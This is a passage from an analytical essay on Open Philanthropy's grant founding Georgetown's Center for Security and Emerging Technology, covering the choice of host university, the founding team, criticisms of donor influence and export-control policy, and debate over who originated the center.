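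Another attraction was that many of Georgetown's graduates worked directly in policy. Careers in Washington depend heavily on trust, so a shared university can help a new organization get its first meetings. Georgetown was also already sending students into government, which could help the center with its aim of training people for government work. Matheny connected this to what he called the university's historical commitment to public service.

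Matheny was also drawn to Georgetown's work in law, ethics and public policy. The university was bringing together its centers on technology's social effects in a Technology and Society Initiative, and he wanted CSET to add security to their discussions. He thought Georgetown had an advantage over universities that focused so much on technology that they missed its consequences. But a university with a larger engineering school might have offered more machine learning experts, whom CSET also needed.

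Ethics seems to have mattered more in Georgetown's description of the center than in the center's research plan. Georgetown announced that the ethical implications of new technology in international security would be a key focus, but none of the three streams of work Matheny described was specifically about ethics, and neither were the goals Open Philanthropy published.

Matheny's last reason was that CSET's offices would be beside Georgetown's Law Center, next to the Capitol, making it easier to meet lawmakers and their staff. This is the easiest of his reasons for an outsider to confirm. The site was also across town from the main campus, where the School of Foreign Service is. Matheny had complained that technologists and analysts worked too far apart, but he accepted some distance from the faculty he admired in order to be close to Congress.

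Georgetown claimed in its announcement that it beat "a number of other top 25 universities" to win the center, but didn't name them, say who made the choice or explain whether any of them made an offer. Toner's remark that the founders "were able to find" a home at Georgetown is consistent with a search, but she did not name other candidates either. Johns Hopkins would have been an obvious possibility, since Matheny had two degrees from it and it had a well-regarded school of international affairs in Washington. The founders did not say in their 2019 interviews whether they approached it, or whether they considered joining an existing think tank or setting up independently.

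### What the university added and what it cost

A new center with $55 million can hire staff and rent offices fairly quickly, but earning officials' respect takes much longer. Toner said that Georgetown's reputation for work on security and its connections to decision-makers made it much easier for CSET to get started. She thought the university's name also helped with hiring, because it reassured people taking a risk on a new organization that it would last. Founders Pledge also cited the partnership as one of the things that eased its concerns about funding a new organization.

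Georgetown also had staff and systems that CSET did not have to build for itself. In *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, Matheny used CSET as an example of a small group that could draw on the infrastructure of a much larger institution. He thought highly innovative groups often worked this way. For a research center, that infrastructure would typically include payroll, libraries and legal advice.

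The dean's support also mattered, because a center inside a school often needs its dean's help to hire people, find space and get decisions from the central administration. Toner recalled that Joel Hellman, dean of the School of Foreign Service, was "really excited about making CSET work." Hellman said publicly that CSET would help Georgetown stay ahead in training leaders. The grant was very large for his school and would have excited most deans, so his enthusiasm is better evidence that CSET would get help than that its research plan was sound.

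In return, the center gave up some money and some control. Universities commonly keep part of a grant for overheads, the shared costs of buildings and administration. Neither Georgetown's announcement nor Open Philanthropy's grant page gives a figure for CSET, so it isn't clear how much of the $55 million was available for the center's own work. Each 10% the university kept would have been $5.5 million, or $1.1 million a year.

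University rules and lawyers can also affect the research. In 2024 Anna Puglisi, a former CSET researcher, told a House committee that the Chinese genetics company BGI had threatened her with a libel claim over a report she had written at the center. She said Georgetown had not at first agreed to cover her legal costs. The university later said it stood fully behind the report and was prepared to defend it and its authors. Because CSET is part of Georgetown, the university made part of the decision about how to respond. The leaders of an independent think tank would have made that decision themselves, though they might have had less money to fight the claim.

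Another difficulty is that universities tend to reward academics more for journal articles than for advice that officials use. Matheny told Schneider that RAND attracted researchers who were frustrated with this. CSET partly avoided the problem by recruiting research fellows, most of them early in their careers, to lead policy projects lasting a few months. It hoped they would later take government jobs.

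### The founding team and the early design

Open Philanthropy described seven members of the founding team besides Matheny. Most had worked in government or advised it:

| Member | First role at CSET | Earlier or other work |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Department of Homeland Security, IARPA |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology |
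| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Open Philanthropy; study of Chinese AI in Beijing |
| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Business research at Gartner; consulting for federal agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Taught cybersecurity and statecraft at the School of Foreign Service |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Chief judge of the military appeals court; National Security Council |
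| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Pentagon cyber policy; cybersecurity research at Harvard |

Matheny added that the initial team included people who had worked on strategy at the AI company DeepMind and on policy and ethics at OpenAI. Security officials would find the group familiar, since it included a judge, a CIA analyst and a Pentagon planner. Several members already knew Georgetown or Matheny. Hannas had taught Chinese at the university, and Murdick had worked at IARPA. These connections probably helped CSET start quickly, but they also meant that many of its first senior people came from the circles it intended to advise.

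The center divided its researchers into two teams. The analysis team chose a question with the center's leaders, researched it for several months and wrote the report. The data science team obtained and organized the data the analysts needed, including published papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés. Toner said the founders' hypothesis was that public data contained a good deal about AI that others had missed, especially intelligence agencies, which had overlooked it because it was not secret. Hannas and Murdick suited this approach because Hannas had worked in the CIA's unit for openly available sources and Murdick had led data science at a large philanthropy.

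An early project on AI talent shows how the teams were supposed to work together. Policymakers wanted to know whether the United States was attracting enough skilled people and how it compared with China. Data on students and researchers could show where they lived and how they moved between countries. An analyst could then examine immigration rules and suggest specific changes to work visas and green cards. Toner expected most of CSET's value to come from having time to work out practical options that busy officials could adopt, rather than from brilliant new ideas.

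RAND was the founders' main model. When Wiblin asked for a past success, Toner cited RAND's early Cold War work on nuclear strategy, which helped develop the idea that nuclear powers could deter each other because each could destroy the other. Matheny told Statecraft that CSET also hired from RAND and that its reports resembled RAND's, down to the font. One recruit was Igor Mikolic-Torreira, a former RAND senior fellow. LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University* lists him as CSET's director of analysis.

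The founders left room for CSET to change its focus. They had considered biotechnology but thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins was already doing excellent work on it. They saw quantum computing and hypersonic weapons as possible later topics. Toner expected AI to remain important, but said that if it faded from attention as blockchain had, CSET could move on to something more useful.

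CSET was set up to bring technical knowledge to Washington, but in mid-2019 its team was weakest in machine learning. The data scientists understood it better than many of the analysts did, but CSET was still looking for a full-time specialist who knew the foundations of the research. Until it found one, it relied on outside fellows to check its work, including two who worked at leading AI laboratories that CSET studied.

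## What critics of the grant say

Most criticism of the CSET grant is part of a larger complaint about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. CSET was Open Philanthropy's most expensive AI project in 2019, but Open Philanthropy also funded AI specialists elsewhere, and critics often treat all of them as one network. Some of their criticisms apply to other grantees rather than to CSET.

### One donor and much of the expertise

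The complaint reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington." Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the article in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Lazzaro described the funder as tied to leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and called its influence covert.

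Georgetown and Open Philanthropy both announced the CSET grant in February 2019, so "covert" is a poor description of it. The charge about placing fellows in government mainly concerns another grantee, the Horizon Institute. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The complaint applies differently to CSET, which is a research center whose staff sometimes move into government.

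The case against this kind of giving is that a donor can influence policy without giving anyone orders. Matheny and Toner both said that officials had too little time to work through technical questions about AI. Officials in that position rely on experts and feel safer when several of them agree. But if one donor chose and paid most of the experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the donor will tend to pick people who share its outlook. Even if every expert is honest, the donor's priorities can crowd out other priorities, and voters can't remove a donor.

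Open Philanthropy's own reasoning gives this argument some support. It wanted trusted people in place before the big decisions came, and it backed Matheny partly because he shared its values. It had also funded the Danzig report it cited and Founders Pledge, which relied on Open Philanthropy's research when recommending the center. A busy official could easily have mistaken Open Philanthropy, the report and Founders Pledge for three independent sources in favor of the same approach.

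Open Philanthropy's defense is that the people it pays disagree with one another. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2024) wrote that the organization's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that its grantees often supported different and sometimes nearly opposite ones. He said it had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed risks on that scale.

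This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy dictates policy, but a weaker one to the charge that it sets the agenda, because experts can argue fiercely about how to prevent an AI catastrophe and still neglect other subjects. But CSET is not a very good example of this, since its first projects were on immigration, talent and technical standards. A count of a dozen or so fellows also doesn't measure how much of Washington's AI expertise one donor paid for, because it leaves out everyone employed by others.

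### Cruz's letters to federal agencies

On July 1, 2024, Senator Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the complaint in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter cited Bordelon's article and was about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, nonprofits and other organizations lend staff to federal agencies. Cruz noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for more than 100 actions, yet the government had hired only 150 people into AI roles by April 2024. He suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

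Cruz asked the department to name everyone working there under such arrangements, describe their AI work and provide the written agreements. He also wrote to three other agencies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He had a solid argument for asking, because agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out who has lent staff to whom.

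Citing a New York Post report, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He also cited the placement of associates of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in the White House science office. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside to weaken their competitors. A donor with an interest in an AI company could have that motive, but paying a fellow's salary does not prove it. Muehlhauser later wrote that organizations funded on Open Philanthropy's advice regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose, as well as some the companies supported.

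The letter does not mention CSET. It asked about staff working under a 2023 order, by which time Matheny had left the White House.

### Buchanan's move to the White House

The Washington Examiner applied the argument directly to CSET in April 2026. Using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, it reported that Matheny had used the personnel law to bring Ben Buchanan into the White House to help with AI policy. Buchanan was then running CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI.

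Critics allege a conflict of interest in which Moskovitz funded a center whose former staff then made policy that suited Anthropic, an AI company he partly owned. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. CSET then got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, and so mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place.

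Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He said Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET do not prove that the center or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

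The documents also weaken part of the wider complaint, because they show that an assignment under the personnel law does not by itself mean that a donor is paying an official. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers ultimately covered the cost.

The dates also weaken the charge. Open Philanthropy recommended the founding grant two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so the grant can't have been meant to help that investment. The $38.92 million grant of August 2021 came after the round, so a conflict of interest was possible from then on. But the Examiner's evidence of what Anthropic wanted dates from 2025, more than two years after the government introduced the main chip controls in October 2022. Export controls also had support from national security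 hawks with no connection to Moskovitz. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The Examiner also put Open Philanthropy's support for CSET from 2019 to 2021 at $97 million. The three grants on the funder's pages total about $101.9 million, though Georgetown was to use much of the last one after 2021, and the difference does not affect the argument.

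Open Philanthropy had said it wanted CSET to train people for important policy roles, and by that standard Buchanan's move was a success. Critics who think donors should not be able to buy this kind of influence can object to the move for that reason, even without the conflict of interest.

### The campaign against effective altruism

Attacks on Open Philanthropy's wider network became more partisan after Trump returned to office. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, had claimed Open Philanthropy bought a global public relations campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed the gap on what he called "propaganda money." Fortune also printed a defense that described the funding as "thoughtful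 nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

The poll shows that Americans were more worried, but it does not show why. The two countries differ in news media, politics and recent economic growth. To show that donations caused the difference, Sacks would have needed to compare attitudes before and after the spending, or between people who had and had not encountered the messages it paid for.

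Fox News returned to the subject in September 2026. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported accusations that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism." Eight days later Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the Trump administration's attacks on the movement and reported critics' view that the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI. These disputes about a movement and its main donor have little to do with whether the center gave good advice, although they could make officials in a Republican administration less willing to listen to it.

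### Whether advice has predictable effects

Another objection, which doesn't depend on who funded the center, is that the effects of policy advice are hard to predict. Wiblin raised it with Toner in 2019 as the criticism he heard most often when he encouraged people to work on AI policy. An adviser may understand the immediate effect of a recommendation, but the later effects are much harder to see because government is chaotic and full of unintended consequences. Even a very clever person who knows the system well may be unable to tell which advice will help and which will hurt.

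Wiblin had already suggested another version of this criticism in the same conversation. Toner thought AI resembled electricity more than nuclear weapons, because it would gradually change many activities. Wiblin asked what a group studying electricity and security in the late 19th century could usefully have done. Every country was going to get electricity, and it isn't obvious that good advice would have changed much. On this view, paying for policy research may have very little effect.

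Toner agreed that unpredictability was a good reason to distrust grand plans with many steps and many people. She said CSET was not trying to get the whole government to carry out an AI strategy, which she thought would be risky even if it were possible. Different agencies were going to act on AI anyway, for example by regulating self-driving cars or restricting foreign students, and CSET hoped to make those actions better informed and more likely to have their intended effects.

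She thought this kind of work offered plenty of "low-hanging fruit" because officials are so busy. Someone who understands the technology and cares about the outcome can improve a decision slightly by raising a consideration that others have missed. Her example came from Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, which describes how Robert Kennedy influenced the American response to the Cuban Missile Crisis. As she recalled it, Kennedy thought more than the others in the room about what would happen to civilians, and this changed his whole approach. She admitted that the example was grandiose and that few people ever get such a chance.

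CSET's early recommendations were much more modest. It advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work on standards for the safety and reliability of AI systems and to set up a national site for testing them. On immigration, it looked for changes that agencies or the president could make without new legislation, because Toner thought any immigration bill would get caught up in a much larger political fight. The effects of proposals like these are easier to follow than those of a national strategy, because researchers can see whether an agency issues a standard and whether companies use it.

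Toner's answer is most convincing against the idea that advisers should stay silent. If officials will act anyway, it is reasonable to expect them to do better on average when they are informed. The answer is less convincing against what Muehlhauser called sign uncertainty, the worry about whether the effect will be good or bad. A small change usually limits the damage from a mistake, but it also limits the benefit, and Open Philanthropy needed CSET to have a chance of very large benefits to justify $55 million.

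She was more tentative about electricity, saying she had not thought about it as much as she would have liked. But she said people could probably have worked out earlier what it would make possible, such as much faster communication between commanders and their troops. She also thought that military leaders might have avoided a great deal of suffering in the First World War if they had understood in advance what machine guns would do to soldiers in trenches. These cases suggest that foresight would have been valuable, but they don't show that anyone could have provided it or that generals would have listened.

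The Kennedy story also supports the critics of donor influence. Kennedy stood out because he cared more about one particular consequence, which required no special technical knowledge. If one person with different concerns can change such an important decision, it matters a great deal who chooses the people involved.

### Rivalry with China and catastrophic risk

The socialist magazine Jacobin has accused CSET of encouraging competition with China, an objection that someone who fears an AI catastrophe might also raise about a center for security policy. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) calls increased economic hostility toward China the most serious danger of effective altruism in Washington. It argues that CSET appeared to have directed the October 2022 chip controls, citing as evidence that senior White House officials had earlier spoken and written, as members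 or alumni of CSET, about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI relative to America's.

This is good evidence that people from CSET brought the idea with them into government. It is weaker evidence that the center directed the policy, since other officials and advisers also wanted to restrict exports. But Buchanan has not distanced himself from the aim. He told the Examiner that his whole career had been about keeping America ahead of China in AI and making AI safe.

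Open Philanthropy had hoped that CSET would make security officials think less about superiority and more about accidents. Someone who shares that hope could still support the chip controls, reasoning that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. But the controls might instead convince China's leaders that they are in a race and must speed up, so Jacobin's charge is serious even for readers who don't share its politics.

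In 2019, Toner did not sound like an advocate of rivalry. She told Wiblin that nuclear weapons were a poor comparison for AI, because a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI gradually improves many kinds of software. The machine learning systems of the time were also too easy to fool and too unpredictable for most battlefield uses. She expected restrictions on AI research to drive good researchers abroad, and she wanted the United States to rely on its ability to attract talented people. Her testimony to Congress's commission on China had included a chart of patent holders' migration, which she read as showing a net gain of about 190,000 for the United States and a net loss of around 50,000 for China.

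These views address only part of the criticism. Toner was discussing published research and algorithms, which anyone can copy, whereas chips are physical goods that a government can stop at the border. She also said CSET had so far focused on US-China competition, largely because policymakers kept asking about it. A center that takes its topics from security officials is likely to spend more time on rivals than on shared dangers, even if its staff would choose differently.

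Following officials' interests can also lead a center away from work on catastrophic risk. Wiblin asked Toner whether anyone at CSET thought about AI systems that could reason generally and learn new tasks as people do. She said the subject was interesting to read about on weekends but not part of her day job. CSET wanted to be useful for decisions in the near future, and she thought Washington had a "healthy skepticism" about the idea.

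Wiblin raised this as a question rather than a criticism, but the answer is awkward for a grant that Open Philanthropy had classified under the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy could reply that its concern never depended on general intelligence, since Muehlhauser's example of transformative AI was a set of narrow systems in nuclear command. It could also argue that a new center had to earn officials' trust on familiar subjects first. Both replies are reasonable, but the second holds only if the center eventually turns to the larger risks.

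### Muehlhauser's reply and Habryka's objections

Muehlhauser wrote his 2024 post mainly for people in and around effective altruism, who he thought had misunderstood which AI projects Open Philanthropy supported and why. He wrote that the funder did not necessarily agree with everything its grantees did, and that it turned down most proposals for many reasons, so a rejection did not mean it thought a project was bad. He also stressed how unsure his organization was about the size of the risk from AI, which dangers were most worrying and what would reduce them. Because of this, most of its AI money had gone to developing talent and to basic research, and less to campaigns for specific measures. In 2020, he had given much the same reason for supporting CSET.

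He also tried to correct the impression that Open Philanthropy was protecting AI companies. He thought the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions and needed substantial regulation. He wanted critics to speak out against reckless behavior more often, and he thought whistleblowers deserved protection.

Muehlhauser was more defensive about party politics. He wrote that almost all the American policy work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, but that most people in the field were personally left of center. He therefore considered work with conservatives especially urgent, and said his team regularly recommended such projects to "several funders." When a commenter named Jason noted that he had not said whether Good Ventures was among them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center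 advocacy on AI. He added that the limits were fuzzy, and that other donors had millions of dollars available but promising projects were scarce.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, thought the original post had made Good Ventures look more open than it was. In the lukeprog discussion, he argued that the foundation still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences largely determined what happened. He estimated that it gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. He also guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt an organization's chances of a grant, much more than criticizing Open Philanthropy would.

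Muehlhauser denied the 95% figure, including for his own AI governance and policy team. Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but accepted that it might be substantially lower in AI policy, where he knew less. Neither published a full breakdown, and Habryka said his belief about the consequences of criticizing the donor was a guess.

The exchange concerns the funder's position in 2024, after its relationship with Good Ventures had changed, so it can't show what constrained the CSET grant in 2019. But it does weaken one defense against the charge of donor influence, Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy's staff welcomed disagreement. Even if they did, a project also depended on what the donors were willing to support.

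### Facts and values

Better records could settle several of these disputes. If agencies published their agreements for borrowed staff, anyone could see who lent each person and who paid. A survey of Washington's AI specialists by source of income would show how much of the expertise one donor supports. Two other questions are also factual: how far people from CSET shaped the chip controls, and whether those controls made a dangerous race with China more or less likely. Historians may still disagree about the second question decades from now.

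Whether rich donors should pay for advice that governments rely on is a question of values. People who believe that public expertise should be publicly funded could object to CSET even if its researchers were completely honest and independent. Others could accept the same facts and support the grant because they think AI might cause a catastrophe and that the government will not pay for enough advice in time. People also disagree about whether American leadership in AI is worth having for its own sake.

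The objection about unpredictable effects depends partly on whether informed advice improves decisions on average, which evidence could show. It also depends on how much risk of making things worse a private donor is entitled to take on everyone else's behalf, which is a moral question that evidence could not answer.

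## Open Philanthropy's search for a way to fund AI policy in Washington

How much influence Open Philanthropy had over CSET depends partly on who came up with the idea for the center. If Open Philanthropy designed it and then looked for a director, it chose the center's purpose before anyone joined, whereas if a founder brought it a plan, it mainly chose the founder. Its other policy grants help show which account is closer to what happened, and give some idea of what it could have funded at existing think tanks.

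### Policy grants from 2016 to 2020

In the 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser listed every grant it had made at least partly to improve AI governance, by which he meant the norms, laws and institutions that affect how AI turns out. The list has 37 entries and starts in 2015. Most of the early recipients were researchers or groups concerned with AI risk in general. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy supported AI Impacts, the Future of Life Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and work by Robin Hanson at George Mason University. The first Washington think tank on the list is CNAS, which received money in 2017 for Danzig's work.

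The table covers the awards to think tanks, policy centers and consulting firms that work on American security. The sum for the consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel comes from Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*, which copies Open Philanthropy's page. The other sums come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

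| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | CNAS | $260,000 | Danzig's report, a workshop and speeches |
| July 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 over two years | Seminars on AI policy |
| September 2018 | CNAS | $400,352 | Spreading the ideas in Danzig's report |
| January 2019 | Georgetown University | $55,000,000 over five years | Starting CSET |
| February 2020 | Wilson Center | $368,440 over two years | Continuing the seminars |
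| February 2020 | WestExec | $540,000 | Report on how the Defense Department tests deep learning systems |
| June 2020 | Wilson Center | $496,540 | Additional seminars |
| September 2020 | Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Stanford | $67,000 | Planning projects on AI accidents and technology competition |
| September 2020 | Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel | $25,000 | Exploring projects on AI accidents and technology competition |
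| October 2020 | CNAS | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| 2020 | CNAS | $24,350 | Planning projects on AI governance |
| 2020 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | $118,307 | Planning projects on AI accidents and technology competition |
| 2020 | RAND | $30,751 | Andrew Lohn's early research on AI assurance |

The three awards before CSET totaled about $1.06 million, so the CSET grant was about 52 times their combined size. The nine awards in 2020 totaled about $1.79 million, roughly a sixth of what Georgetown was to receive for CSET in an average year. Open Philanthropy later changed some of these amounts, including those for WestExec and CSIS, so its original commitments may have been somewhat different.

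The earliest Washington grants funded efforts to present ideas to officials. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought Danzig was a particularly good person to communicate its message because of his experience in national security. It also intended the 2018 renewal to reach security leaders abroad.

Seminars at the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum in Washington, could make AI policy a more prominent subject in the capital. According to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (2018)*, they might also help Open Philanthropy "identify and empower one or more influential thinkers" there, which was a key part of its AI policy strategy. Open Philanthropy was thus looking for influential people to support by July 2018, while Matheny was still running IARPA. Six months later, it recommended $55 million for a center under his direction.

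Muehlhauser often lists a person's name beside the institution's. CNAS received money for Danzig and later for Scharre, RAND for Lohn, and Oxford and Yale for the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy was choosing individuals and paying the places where they worked. The CSET grant follows the same pattern on a much larger scale, except that the center where Matheny would work did not yet exist.

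When Open Philanthropy awarded the CSET grant, Danzig's report had been out for eight months, but the Wilson Center was only six months into a two-year program, too early to judge the results. The grant therefore did not follow an orderly search in which Open Philanthropy tried existing think tanks and found them wanting. Muehlhauser wrote that yearly spending on AI governance varied greatly with staff time and with the opportunities his team happened to discover.

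Staff time was short in 2018. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Muehlhauser had led a drive from February to December to recruit research analysts. Muehlhauser also investigated the CSET grant. One large grant to a team that would find its own projects takes far less of a funder's attention than fifty grants of about a million dollars each.

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was holding funds in reserve and tentatively expected to spend a lot on the long-run future, although that work was generally less "shovel-ready" than work on its other causes. A former IARPA director ready to start a center would have been a welcome exception. Karnofsky did not connect these points to CSET, but they may help explain why the grant was so large.

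Open Philanthropy went back to funding established organizations in 2020. Some of the awards were for work on assurance, or ways to establish that an AI system will behave as its users expect. Open Philanthropy gave RAND a small planning grant for Lohn to study available methods. It also paid WestExec, a consulting firm co-founded by the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, $540,000 to write and distribute a report, according to Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*.

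By then Muehlhauser counted better assurance among the few goals his team had come to think would probably help. Open Philanthropy could pay an existing organization to work on a definite goal like this, but it gave CSET a much broader job, advising governments on questions that nobody could yet specify. It also kept funding the Wilson Center's seminars, still partly to find influential people, so it evidently did not expect CSET to do everything.

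### Who began CSET

Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy in 2019 that Open Philanthropy had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C." over the previous couple of years. The same article credits Matheny with the concept for CSET, but quotes no one involved on that point. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't establish whether Open Philanthropy approached Matheny or he approached them.

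Open Philanthropy wrote on the founding grant page that Matheny had "assembled" the team and that CSET had identified its own goals, which also suggests that Open Philanthropy backed someone else's project. Open Philanthropy would have had a reason to describe events this way if it wanted CSET to look independent, but the description may still be accurate.

Karnofsky's review offers some indirect support for this. It quotes the plans that Open Philanthropy had published a year earlier, which include more grants on AI risk but no think tank. If Open Philanthropy was already planning one, it did not announce the plan.

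Toner's account supports the same conclusion. She told Wiblin and Harris that she was in China, "in learn and explore mode," when she heard about the chance to work with Matheny in Washington. She had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy before going to Beijing, so the plan for CSET probably took shape after she left, though she may not have known about every early conversation.

In the same interview, however, Toner said it was important that Matheny "was able to come in and lead it," which suggests that a project already existed when he joined. Others may have seen the need for a center and then recruited him, or she may only have meant that he was free to take the job.

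Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, gives Matheny much more of the credit. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), he told Toner his theory that the center exists only because of Matheny. He thought the funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's rapid progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them to. Schneider knew how hard that was from years of making a similar argument to unconvinced people, but he did not claim to have seen the negotiations. Toner neither confirmed nor disputed the theory.

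Matheny's reputation probably mattered a great deal, as Schneider says, but Open Philanthropy may already have known more than he thinks. It had funded work on AI and security before the grant, and Toner had become interested in the subject while working there. She recalled that in about 2017 people in AI would ask why anyone talked of a race with China, and she had to explain that American security officials were already preparing for a much broader competition.

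Later grant pages seem to give Open Philanthropy a larger role. In January 2021 it described CSET as "incubated by our January 2019 support," and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* repeats the phrase with slight changes. Incubating an organization usually means helping it through its first years, often with staff, office space or advice as well as money. If Open Philanthropy meant this, it was closely involved in building the center.

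But both pages describe the grant itself as having incubated CSET, which may mean only that the money got the center started. An organization can also incubate another person's idea. Open Philanthropy was familiar with the word because it recommended what GiveWell called incubation grants. CSET's staff reviewed the January 2021 page while Matheny was still director, so they could have objected if they thought it misrepresented the center's origins.

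Georgetown put even more emphasis on the money, writing in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the grant "is creating" the center. On the same day, Muehlhauser wrote more modestly, referring only to "our support for the launch." The university's version is true in that CSET would not have existed at that size without the grant, but it doesn't establish who designed the center.

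Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in January 2019, but Karnofsky counted it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* confirms that it belonged to the earlier review. Open Philanthropy had therefore probably done most of the work by the end of 2018. If the CSET grant took the six months or more that a large project can need, talks began by about July 2018, before Matheny left IARPA. This is a rough estimate based on a typical schedule, and Open Philanthropy may have moved faster for a candidate it already admired.

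Matheny's first written proposal, with its date, would settle much of the question, as would his 2017 and 2018 correspondence with Open Philanthropy and Muehlhauser's internal case to senior leadership. If the earliest document is Matheny's outline of a center, Open Philanthropy backed his project, but if it is an internal memo proposing a think tank and listing possible directors, he was closer to a recruit. Early drafts of the agreement with Georgetown could also show who proposed the focus on AI and who chose the first staff.

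On current evidence, the idea more likely came from Matheny than from Open Philanthropy. *Inside Philanthropy* says so directly, and Open Philanthropy's other grants show that it liked to find capable people and support their work. But it was more involved than a donor that only reviews applications. It had been looking for influential people in Washington, and one of its former analysts became the center's director of strategy.

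### A new center or an existing one

Some people doubted that the subject needed a new institution. Toner told ChinaTalk that when the founders said they wanted a whole organization for emerging technology and national security, people responded, "A whole organization? Like, four people?"

If people in the field thought four was plenty, established think tanks were unlikely to build a team of 30 on their own. This supports the case for the new center, but only weakly, because Toner was recalling a conversation from about six years earlier, had just taken charge of the center, and did not say who the doubters were. They also had some reason for doubt, since in 2019 she had named CNAS and CSIS as think tanks already working in the area and described the existing analysis as only "a little bit lacking."

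On the founding grant page, Open Philanthropy explained why officials needed advice and why it trusted Matheny's team, but it did not compare a new center with a larger program at an existing one. When Wiblin asked Toner why other institutions had not done more, she said that they were short of time and money, which made it hard to take on a new subject, and that few people understood both the technology and the policy. An extra $11 million a year would have solved the money problem at CNAS or CSIS too. The shortage of people would have affected any host, including Georgetown.

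An existing organization can usually produce a single report faster than a new one. Danzig had a draft before the first CNAS grant, and CNAS published the finished version nine months after the grant. WestExec won its contract in February 2020, and Flournoy and her colleagues produced their report the same year. Six months after its own grant, CSET still had most of its early research in draft, but it had hired about 30 people. A small project grant could not have paid for that many hires at any organization.

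Officials also already knew established think tanks such as CNAS and CSIS, while CSET had to rely on Georgetown's name and its founders' contacts. Being known already matters less when a new center's founders are as well connected as Matheny, and the advantage shrinks as the center produces good work.

Open Philanthropy defined the subjects of its smaller awards much more narrowly than CSET's goals. In 2020 it paid CSIS, CISAC and the consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel to explore almost the same topic, AI accidents and technology competition. The three organizations probably did not choose that topic independently in the same year, although Open Philanthropy wrote the project descriptions and may have made the projects sound more alike than they were. Its award to WestExec was a contract for a particular report.

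A founding grant gives the funder influence before the center has other donors or staff who would rather work on something else. Open Philanthropy could study Matheny's views before committing any money, and could expect the whole center to work on emerging technology. At CNAS or CSIS, AI would have competed with every other subject in defense and foreign policy.

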